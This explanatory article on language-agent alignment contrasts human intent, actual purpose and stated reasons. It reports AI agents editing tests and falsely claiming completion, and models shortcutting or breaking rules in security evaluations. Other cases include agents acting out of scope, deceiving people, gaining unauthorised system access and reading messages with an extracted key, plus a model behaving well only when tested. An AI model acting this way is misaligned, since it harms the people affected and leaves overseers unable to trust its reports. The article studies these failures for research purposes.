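# Alignment of Language Agents: Human Intent, Actual Purpose and Stated Reasons

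## What a language agent is and what it means to align one

A language agent is an AI system that works through text. Someone gives it a task in words, a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) writes the next commands, and ordinary software carries them out. Much recent research concerns agents that write and repair computer code.

Aligning a language agent means getting it to do what people want, or at least to try to. This raises two questions. Is the agent pursuing what the person meant? And do the reasons it gives accurately describe what it is pursuing? The second question would hardly arise for a chess program, which gives no reasons. But a language agent writes plans, reasoning and reports as it works, and a person without time to check the work will tend to rely on that text.

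### From instruction to final report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents an example session with its coding agent in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a short program that runs part of the main program and checks the result against what the programmers expect; auth.ts is the file to repair. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, then edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model's last message, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", contains no further requests, and the session ends.

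The model only writes text. A tool is an operation, such as reading a file or running a command, that the surrounding software performs when the model requests it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The software also adds the model's reasoning, which in Bolin's sample record consists of a short readable summary and a block of encrypted content. The model's earlier output is therefore part of its input at every later step.

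A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the prompt nears that limit, the software replaces the older part of the session with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the session, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again with every request. An agent that breaks a rule late in a long task may do so because the rule is no longer in its prompt.

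Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, but each turn still ends with a message to the user. That message means the model has stopped calling tools. The basic loop doesn't check the message against the work, though developers can add their own checks.

### An older and a newer sense of the term

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) used "language agent" more narrowly than is common now, for machine-learning systems that could act only by producing natural-language text. Their examples were models such as GPT-3 and agents that played text-based games. They contrasted these with delegate agents, which act on a person's behalf, usually in the physical world. A system that can only write seemed easier to control, and perhaps easier to understand, since people follow an explanation in words more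 readily than a robot's movements. They added that language agents would still need incentives to give true and useful explanations.

"Alignment of Language Agents" (2021) distinguishes agents that communicate in text from agents that act on the user's behalf, but describes the line as fuzzy because someone could connect the text output to machinery. Developers have since connected language models' output to command lines and file systems, so a present-day coding agent does both.

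In the newer sense, a language agent also has memory and goals. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes a language agent as a language model plus one or more files of plain sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory and a "memory stream" that records what it observes. The program feeds important memories to the model, which writes a plan for the next day and revises it as things happen. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day canvassing his neighbours.

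Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that anyone can find out a language agent's goals by reading its stored sentences. This depends on the model's choices following those sentences. They address the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own by arguing that the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent, and that it could carry a long-term plan forward only by writing it into a memory that people can read. The first part of this reply is now out of date. The prompt that Bolin describes lists the model's tools and the folders it may write to, and includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission.

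### Behaviour and intent

Kenton and colleagues begin with what they call behaviour alignment, the problem of building an agent "that behaves in accordance with what a human wants". Intent alignment requires only that the agent *intend* to do what the human wants, and treats whether it succeeds as a matter of competence. They take this distinction from the researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed it in 2018 and later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do.

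An agent can therefore be intent-aligned and still make mistakes. While trying to repair a program, it might misread the code and change the wrong line, or make a correct repair without knowing that a second program relied on the old behaviour. The user does not get what they wanted in either case, but better knowledge or skill would have prevented the failure. An agent can also behave well without being intent-aligned. If it aims only at making the tests pass, it will repair the program properly whenever that happens to be the easiest way to pass them. Greater skill would only make this agent better at reaching the wrong goal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving intent alignment might help to avoid the most damaging behaviour, because the remaining failures would come from mistakes rather than malice.

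It is not obvious where to draw this division, since an agent that badly misunderstands what its user wants may act just like one that is pursuing something else. Kenton and colleagues concede that nobody at the time knew how to define "trying to do something" mathematically, though later work has proposed formal definitions of intention. They also reject simply asking the system what it is trying to do, because we would not know whether to trust the answer.

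"What a human wants" is no easier to define. Kenton and colleagues ask whose wants should count, from one person to all of humanity, and whether to go by people's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, or their well-being. Developers already want models to do more than follow instructions literally. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ask for care about people's deeper interests and intentions. They also acknowledge that the model's behaviour might not always live up to the document.

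### An agent that edits the tests

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a program so that its failing tests pass. The agent opens the test file and changes the expected results to match the faulty program's output. It runs the tests, which now pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug. This session differs from Anthropic's worked session only in which file the agent chose to edit, and a user who read only the closing message could not tell the two apart.

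There are three things to keep separate here:

- Human intent is what the person giving the task meant to have done, including limits they left unsaid. This person wanted a working program. The tests were a way of telling whether it worked, and the person probably never thought to say that the agent should leave them alone.
- Actual purpose is the outcome that in fact explains why the agent acts as it does, whether or not it says so. Here that may be passing tests, by whatever change brings them about.
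- A stated reason is any text in which the agent says why it acts. This agent presents what it did as fixing a bug.

The word "may" is needed in the entry on purpose because the agent could have made the same edit for a different purpose. It might have concluded that the program was right and the expected results were out of date. In that case, it was wrong about the facts, but it was trying to help, as the person wanted.

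The example is a simple version of a behaviour researchers have catalogued. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the reward often comes from running tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to whatever judges correctness, including expected outputs and stored reference files. In one of its cases, a fairly mild one, an agent working on the web framework Django acknowledged a constraint against modifying the tests and then wrote a new file into the test folder. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), two software set-ups reported success on a task although the tests passed only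 because the agent had created a replacement.

False reports are just as familiar. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts such claims by type, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstate what the work achieved. In one case the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place and the contribution it was supposed to update had not changed. The errors also seem to be mostly false claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their actions and found nine that conflicted with the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it, though these are small numbers. A larger study by Tang and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*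 (2026), covered 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes it found, but this figure does not measure how often an ordinary session ends in a false report.

All of these are claims about what the agent did, and someone with the record can check them. But a full log of every command would not be enough to check "I changed the tests because they were out of date", since that explains why the agent acted.

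### Four kinds of explanation

A language agent may state its reasons in four places.

- Stored plans. The agent writes down what it means to do and can consult the text later. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, and the inhabitants of Smallville keep theirs in the memory stream. The agent in the example might have written "find the cause, fix it, run the tests".
- Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Here the agent might have written that changing the expected value was the quickest way to a pass. The user may see only a summary of this text, or none of it.
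- After-the-fact reports, in which the agent gives an account of its actions and reasons once it has acted. "I fixed the bug" belongs here.
- Answers to "why did you do that?" The agent writes these only because someone asks, sometimes long after the event.

As the invented lines show, the four can conflict about a single edit. A plan or chain of thought comes before the action and can influence it, while a report or answer comes afterward and may be a reconstruction.

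The blog post *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) gives a good example of an agent's stated reasons. A developer asked several sessions of his agent why they were deleting his tests. One gave an answer he found absurd and could not later remember. The other four, as he paraphrases them without the logs, pointed to his own standing instructions, which made every test the agent's responsibility and treated a single failure as close to failure of the project. They said the agent was "getting anxious", and "if there aren't any tests, they can't fail". The agreement between the four sessions is weak evidence that this explanation is correct. All of them could read the same instructions and were answering the same question, so they could have worked out a likely story without any access to what had produced the deletions. Testing whether the instructions were the cause requires removing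 them and seeing whether the deletions stop.

### Faithful and plausible

Whether an answer satisfies the developer is separate from whether it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a similar distinction for explanations. They call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They mention systems trained to imitate explanations that people wrote. This training encourages text that sounds right to people, but doesn't tie it to how the model reached its decision.

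They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least have made the judge cautious. In the same way, "I fixed the bug" does more harm than a garbled message would, because the user has no reason to open the test file.

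Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Readers need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its decision, so they can only judge how convincing the explanation sounds. An explanation can also help its readers without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

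Researchers still use this distinction for current language models, but faithfulness is still hard to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation leaves out part of the process it describes, so a critic can always find a case where it doesn't match the process. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and input, and whether that is enough for its intended use. A coding agent's explanation of an ordinary bug fix might meet that standard while its explanation of an edit to the tests does not.

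## Why an agent's explanation must report its actual purpose

A coding agent's account of its work can leave out a great deal without harm. The user rarely needs to know which file it opened first. But the user will go on to give the agent other tasks, and what it does with them depends on what it is trying to achieve. The argument for requiring explanations to report the agent's purpose has four steps:

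1. The same behaviour can serve several purposes.
2. Agents with different purposes behave differently once the situation changes.
3. People can deliberately correct a wrong purpose only if they learn of it.
4. An explanation helps them learn of it only if an agent with a wrong purpose would explain itself differently from an agent with the right one.

If all four hold, an explanation has to depend on the agent's purpose. It is not enough for the explanation to mention the user's instruction or sound reasonable.

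### Why purposes matter beyond the behaviour

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent's behaviour, whatever the motive behind it. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* compares several theories of what trained AI systems will want, and notes that each describes a system whose behaviour training would reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives examples. An agent might aim at reward itself. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training because that gets it deployed. Or it might be a patchwork of habits that training happened to reward, such as writing the expected answers into a program and flattering the user. If there is a single best way to act in training, the best-performing version of each agent would act that way. Real training is messier, so some differences may show early.

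Differences in purpose are more likely to show when the situation changes. An agent that only wants the tests to pass has no reason to repair the program once the tests are poorly written or it can edit them, while an agent that wants a working program still does. The follow-up post makes a similar point about reward hacking. An agent that seeks reward for its own sake would look for new ways to get it as they became available, while an agent with a collection of habits fitted to its training is unlikely to carry out a strategy it never practised. Someone who has only seen both agents cheat on a test cannot tell which behaviour to expect from each.

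*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is sceptical about how far this goes. It accepts that a simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests may come to pursue keys for their own sake and neglect the chests. But it argues that more capable systems, trained on a wider range of situations, make fewer and milder errors of this kind, and that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. It adds that no known case comes close to the degree of error that would lead to catastrophe. This is a fair reply to predictions of catastrophe, but the argument about explanations also applies to much smaller errors, such as an agent editing tests when the user wanted a working program. An agent may also be pursuing a goal even if it can explain why that goal is mistaken.

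To correct an agent's wrong purpose deliberately, developers need to know what that purpose is, because the same edit can call for different remedies. Suppose the agent changed the expected results in a test file. If it believed they were out of date, it needs better information about the program. If it wanted a pass by any means, better information might only help it cheat. A user who knows nothing about the agent's purpose can still prevent one kind of damage by making the test file read-only, and developers might change a wrong purpose by luck while training for something else.

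Kenton and colleagues borrow a definition of a reliable signal from research on animal communication. A signal is reliable if some feature of it consistently correlates with an attribute of the sender or its surroundings, and if the receiver benefits from knowing about that attribute. Here the signal is the explanation and the attribute is the agent's purpose. If agents with good and bad purposes give the same explanation, the explanation does not correlate with purpose, so the reader learns nothing about purpose from it, however well written it is.

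*Alignment of Language Agents* calls a message deceptive if it is false and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the message were true. Withholding a message also counts. The paper suggests measuring benefit by the agent's own training objective, for example as higher reward. This definition doesn't require a theory of what the agent intends. If an agent edits the tests, reports a repair and receives approval for it, the report is deceptive even if nobody can determine whether the agent meant to mislead. A false report that didn't benefit the agent would count as an error.

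### Repeating the instruction and revealing the purpose

People sometimes ask that an agent's explanations "track human intent", which can mean two quite different things.

An agent can explain an action by referring to what the person asked for, as in "I changed auth.ts because you asked me to fix the failing tests". Any agent can write this sentence, whatever its actual purpose, because the request is in its prompt.

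An explanation can also let the person compare the agent's purpose with their own intent. This requires the agent to report its actual purpose even when it differs from that intent, and perhaps especially then. The person makes the comparison because they know best what they meant.

Repeating the instruction is a poor substitute for reporting the actual purpose, even when the agent means well, because instructions are incomplete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes people who state only part of their goals, sometimes because they have little experience with agents, and then get a result far from what they expected. It tests whether language models can notice this gap and ask questions that bring out what the user wants. In its banking example, a chatbot asks the customer about their goals before acting on them.

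A restatement that adds detail would be more useful than an echo. If the agent says "I will treat the tests as correct and change only the program", the user can object before any work starts. But this statement is still only evidence that the agent has understood the intent, and an agent can understand what someone wants and pursue something else.

### Four cases

Suppose an agent has repaired a program correctly, so the repair doesn't reveal the agent's purpose. That purpose may or may not match what the person intended, and the agent's explanation may or may not report it faithfully.

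| Agent's purpose | Explanation | What the agent might write | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the intent: a working program | Faithful | "I changed the program because you wanted it to work." | The person relies on the agent, with good reason. |
| Matches the intent: a working program | Unfaithful | "I only wanted the tests to pass." | The person distrusts or retrains an agent that needed no correction. |
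| Differs from the intent: passing tests | Faithful | "I only wanted the tests to pass." | The person sees the mismatch and can correct it. |
| Differs from the intent: passing tests | Unfaithful | "I changed the program because you wanted it to work." | The person relies on the agent by mistake. |

An aligned agent that explains itself faithfully and a misaligned agent that cites the instruction as its reason can do the same work and give the same explanation. The only difference is what produced the explanation, which the person cannot see. Reading it more carefully or asking the agent to write more clearly won't reveal that difference.

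An agent might also write "because you wanted it to work" after every task as a stock phrase. The sentence is true whenever the agent's purpose matches the user's intent. Someone who checked only those tasks would find every explanation accurate, but wouldn't know what the agent would write if its purpose were different. To find out whether the explanations are informative, they would have to check tasks where its purpose doesn't match the intent.

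### How much an innocent account is worth

A worked example makes this more exact. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 agents (5%) have a wrong purpose. The disclosure rate is the share of these 500 whose explanations reveal it. The rest of the 500 give innocent explanations, as do the 9,500 well-aligned agents.

| Disclosure rate | Agents that reveal a wrong purpose | Innocent accounts | Of these, from agents with a wrong purpose | Chance of a wrong purpose after an innocent account |
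|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 25% | 125 | 9,875 | 375 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 450 | 9,550 | 50 | 0.5% |

Write *p* for the chance of a wrong purpose before reading the explanation and *d* for the disclosure rate. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a wrong purpose after an innocent account:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of agents that have a wrong purpose and don't reveal it. The denominator adds the share that are well-aligned, all of which give innocent accounts. With *p* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.25, the result is 0.0375 divided by 0.9875, or 3.8%.

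If the disclosure rate is zero, reading an innocent account doesn't change the reader's estimate of the chance that the agent is hiding its purpose. A rate of 25% exposes 125 agents but hardly changes that estimate for someone who has just read an innocent account. The rate would have to be about 81% to reduce the remaining chance that such an account is false to 1%.

The assumption that well-aligned agents never accuse themselves matters too. If every agent confessed to a wrong purpose a quarter of the time, whatever its real purpose, neither an innocent account nor a confession would change the 5% chance that the agent was misaligned. Even rare false confessions have a large effect because well-aligned agents are so much more common. If 1% of them accused themselves and 25% of the other agents told the truth, there would be 95 false confessions for every 125 true ones.

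The example therefore gives different weight to an admission and to its absence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning text of current models in much the same way. Models that exploit flaws in their reward often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reasoning text may also reveal a model's goals before it has done anything wrong. But where a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful part of the reasoning may not appear in it.

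A single disclosure rate also hides differences between purposes. Researchers measure it by planting a factor that changes a model's behaviour and checking how often the model mentions it. A model may be more open about a harmless factor than about a purpose its users would object to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes the concern that agents with wrong goals may have incentives to deceive people about them. If so, the average rate would overstate how far people can trust an innocent-sounding explanation from such an agent.

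### A true account can still mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that even a causally accurate explanation can give its reader the wrong idea of what the system was doing.

Jacovi and Goldberg study systems that classify a text in two stages. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful because the predictor saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that praises a film about the history of Iran but says the reviewer was "disappointed" by how short it was. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because its selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing the word to "Hawaii" would make the classification positive. But the selector has also learned to imitate the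 words people highlight when they justify their decisions, so it passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor decides from that word. A reader will conclude that the system gave too much weight to an expression of disappointment, when the decision actually depended on the name of a country.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people take both a causal attribution and a social attribution from an explanation. The causal attribution is an account of which events led to the decision, and the social attribution is the beliefs and goals that people read into those events. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" gives both. The two usually go together when a human explains, but an artificial system can follow the causal chain it displays without having anything like the purpose a reader attributes to it. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation human-aligned if the system actually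 behaves the way people think it does when they see the explanation.

They also looked for signs of this in three trained systems by trying to predict each one's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without seeing the words themselves. On news articles in four categories, where guessing would give 25%, they were right 35 to 42% of the time. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer that no ordinary reader would look for. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used this information, only that nothing in the design rules it out.

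They think more convincing explanations would not solve the problem, because the reader wants to understand a decision and may not want to be persuaded that it was right. Instead, they reverse the order of the stages, so that the system first decides from the full text and then highlights words that lead it to the same decision on their own. The reader can then correctly take these words as evidence for a decision already made, though the system may also have relied on words it did not highlight.

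A language agent's report can mislead even when it is literally true. An agent that has tampered with tests may truthfully report, "I updated the expected values and all the tests now pass." But people usually update something because it is out of date, so the reader assumes an innocent purpose that the agent never stated.

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that readers may fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. In its hypothetical example, a self-driving car crashes after debris on its camera makes it misread a speed limit of 20 as 50. The explanation never states that the car was trying to keep to the limit, but a reader may well assume so. The paper also cites an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer-science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to an AI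 system, more strongly when it gave its explanation in natural language.

Readers of a model's reasoning text also have to guess. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They had found the right answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model regenerate the later one. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Removing the sentence that gave the distance made no real difference, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. The test covered school arithmetic and two open models, and participants averaged 20.9% on one model's reasoning and 37.8% on the other's. It tested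 whether people could identify the links between sentences, not the purpose behind them, but a reader who gets the links wrong has a poor basis for inferring the purpose.

### A hope that depends on incentives

These results are relevant to the hope that language agents would be easier to understand because they can explain themselves in words. Kenton and colleagues wanted such explanations so that people could trust that an agent was beneficial before deploying it, but they warned that "explainability doesn't come for free" without the right incentives.

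"Alignment of Language Agents" distinguishes explanations, which people request after an output, from interpretability, which means understanding a system's internal workings. The paper says interpretability will probably be as hard for language agents as for other kinds. If so, any advantage language agents have must come from the text they write, and that advantage disappears if the text does not depend on what the agent is pursuing.

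Users' ordinary approval gives an agent only a weak incentive to tell the truth. In the four cases above, both the aligned and the misaligned agent can please the user by citing the instruction, but a misaligned agent that admits its purpose may lose approval. Training on that approval would reward the agent for hiding its purpose. Kenton and colleagues see a general danger in rewarding systems for being convincing, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth. Fluent language helps dishonest agents explain themselves as much as it helps honest ones.

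### Whether good behaviour is enough

Someone might object that an agent's purpose doesn't matter as long as it does what people want. If an agent has repaired a thousand programs without changing the tests, its user could reasonably stop worrying about why it left them alone.

This seems right for small, repeated tasks where mistakes do little harm, but it becomes doubtful as agents meet new situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as an identification problem. A test is a finite set of interactions, and if two agents with different aims would produce each possible result with the same probability, no rule based on those results can tell them apart. He pays particular attention to agents that respond to signs of being tested. This matters even if the agent isn't scheming, because it may have adapted too closely to the kind of question that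 tests contain.

To show that such an agent is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model to comply whenever the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. The model complied perfectly on those prompts but behaved differently when the prompt indicated an evaluation only indirectly. Because he trained it to behave this way, the result shows that the problem can arise, not how often it does. He also accepts that behavioural tests can find specific failures and establish bounds on an agent's behaviour within the tested range.

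People may struggle to infer a model's objective from its behaviour, even when the behaviour contains clues. In a user study for *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), participants read sample responses from a model and chose the objective behind them from four options. With randomly chosen samples, they were right 25.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With samples that an automated method had selected as representative, they were right 39.9% of the time. The task may be even harder with capable agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as capability grows, because an agent with other aims may find it useful to behave well.

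But Santos-Grueiro's argument applies to explanations too. A written explanation is also output, so an agent that behaves well only when tested could also explain itself well only when tested. Asking an agent for its reasons doesn't solve this problem unless we have independent grounds to think its stated reasons depend on its actual purpose.

### Whether inspecting the network would be better

If researchers could read an agent's purpose directly from the network, they would not need to ask the agent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed a similar hope that looking inside models might let developers work out what dangerous knowledge the models hold and systematically block the tricks that draw it out. Today developers can only find those tricks by trial and error.

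In 2025, researchers in the field did not think they were close to this. Korbak and colleagues wrote that reliable, practical interpretability tools for overseeing agents would require further breakthroughs. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda did not expect current lines of research, in interpretability or any other method, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one safeguard among several. That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to understand models completely, in favour of work it could test on existing models and connect to particular safety problems.

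Even with better tools for inspecting networks, people would still need explanations. Someone would have to turn the measurements into an account that a person could compare with what they meant, and readers could read a false purpose into that account as easily as into the agent's own. The user of a coding agent also usually has no access to its network. Inspection seems more promising as a way to check stated reasons. *From personas to intentions* proposes combining evidence about what models do, how they explain themselves, what researchers find inside them and how they respond to deliberate changes, because two systems with different aims can behave alike on almost every ordinary input.

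## How an agent comes to pursue something other than what was meant

Any purpose a language agent has comes from the training text and procedure its developers choose, the behaviour they reward and the instruction a user later adds. Nobody writes a goal directly into the model. Kenton and colleagues use the term "specification" for what the designer supplies. Misspecification is the gap between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented.

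"Alignment of Language Agents" describes three sources of the gap between what people meant and what an agent pursues: the data, the training process, and situations unlike those in training. The paper does not claim that the list is complete, and recent incidents with agents suggest that the instruction itself is a fourth source.

### Mistakes in the data

Kenton and colleagues use GPT-3's web training text as their language example. The training software removes the last word of a passage and has the model predict it from the rest. The model therefore learns to write what people write, including their prejudices and factual errors. GPT-3's developers filtered the text by its resemblance to a more carefully chosen collection, but there was evidence of bias in that collection too. A model that repeats a popular mistake has learned its training task well, but that task is not quite the one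 its designers had in mind.

In reinforcement learning, the data include the rewards. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but there is no signal that simple for a helpful conversation or well-written code, so designers reward something easier to measure. That substitute may contain a bug or leave out something they didn't think of.

A similar problem appears in current cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string called a flag, which is supposed to show that it solved the exercise. The Decoder reports that all five models AISI examined sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The flag stands in for skill, as a passing test stands in for a working program. Because these were evaluations,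 they show that models exploit a substitute measure, but not which training rewards taught them to.

### Mistakes in the training process

Two training procedures can produce different behaviour from the same rewards. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an agent that people sometimes interrupt. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, values each action as if the agent will make its best choice at the next step. SARSA, a related method, uses the action that actually came next, which a person may have imposed. Q-learning therefore produces behaviour that ignores interruptions, while SARSA doesn't. If a designer wanted interruptions ignored but chose SARSA, checking the rewards would not reveal the mistake.

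One example involving language is a question-answering system whose answers can affect the world. If the system is scored on whether its predictions are correct, it can do well by making self-fulfilling ones. A forecast that a bank will fail might lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

Present-day training has unplanned effects too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a search of the model's reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored. These thoughts became slightly more common over training, though the size of the increase varied between datasets. The parallel is loose because OpenAI doesn't identify a cause, and a model can think about a grader without trying to please it. But an agent that came to seek its grader's approval would have a different purpose from the one its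 designers wanted.

### Situations nobody planned for

A designer may also fail to consider what the agent should do in situations that training didn't cover. Someone asked GPT-3 "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" and it answered as if the question made sense. Adding examples of good replies to nonsense questions helped with some of them, but many others still got nonsense answers. Kenton and colleagues connect this with underspecification, where many models do equally well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but some of them will do badly on other kinds of data.

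The consequences are now more serious when agents meet situations nobody planned for. Anthropic has described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one of its partners. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

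It is hard to say how much of this was a failure of purpose. An agent that believed its instructions thought it was attacking practice targets, as the evaluators had asked. It is less clear what an agent should do when its surroundings start to contradict what it has been told, and a designer who trusts the test environment has little reason to think about that.

### Limits left unsaid

The three routes above concern the people who build the agent. An agent can also pursue something other than what was meant when the person who gives it a task doesn't mention a limit that seems obvious.

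In July 2026 testing, for example, AISI asked agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag, and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, took the other two in a single run. OpenAI notes that AISI did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and that AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

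In some of these actions, the agents tried to deceive real people, though nobody had told them to. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and mistakes in the set-up had led some agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also says, in passages quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

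OpenAI finds a similar habit in ordinary coding work. It attributes most misalignment there to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its reading instructions too permissively, and so treating anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra produce a new final turn for each, and used a monitoring model to look for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged turns, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service without the user's permission and used it to read messages.

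### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

The agent that edits its tests might have acquired its purpose in either of two ways, which need different remedies.

In a hypothetical example, developers train a coding agent on 1,000 repair tasks and reward it whenever the tests pass. The tests are thorough, and an honest repair succeeds 60% of the time. On 100 of the tasks, the developers forgot to lock the test file. An agent that aims to produce a working program gets the reward 600 times. An agent that aims to pass the tests gets it 640 times, 540 from honest repairs on the 900 locked tasks and 100 from changing the expected results on the unlocked ones. Training therefore favours the second agent. This is reward hacking, and the fault lies in the reward, because the developers rewarded passing tests when they wanted working programs.

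Now suppose they lock every test file. Both agents earn the reward 600 times, for the same repairs. The reward favours neither purpose, so which one the agent acquires depends on something else, perhaps which is easier to learn. If it learns to aim at passing tests, nobody will notice until a user leaves a test file unlocked. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has learned a different goal that happened to fit all the training cases. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin.

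Developers who discover reward hacking can correct the reward. With goal misgeneralisation, they could check all 1,000 rewards and find nothing wrong. They would need new training tasks on which the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different actions, such as tasks with unlocked test files where editing the tests earns nothing. This is difficult because they have to think of the wrong goal before they can design a task to expose it.

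Kenton and colleagues discuss a more specific version of the problem, taken from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the one used in training. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which the model acts as if it had the intended objective because doing so serves a different one. Goal misgeneralisation can happen without deception, as with the agent in the example, which never pretended to want a working program.

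Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new tasks. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier flag in a part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says that its training generally penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but that it didn't build training tasks to match this test. It also warns against inferring much about other tasks from a test with two planted services, and AISI's simulations, described below, support that warning.

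### Deception and manipulation without intent

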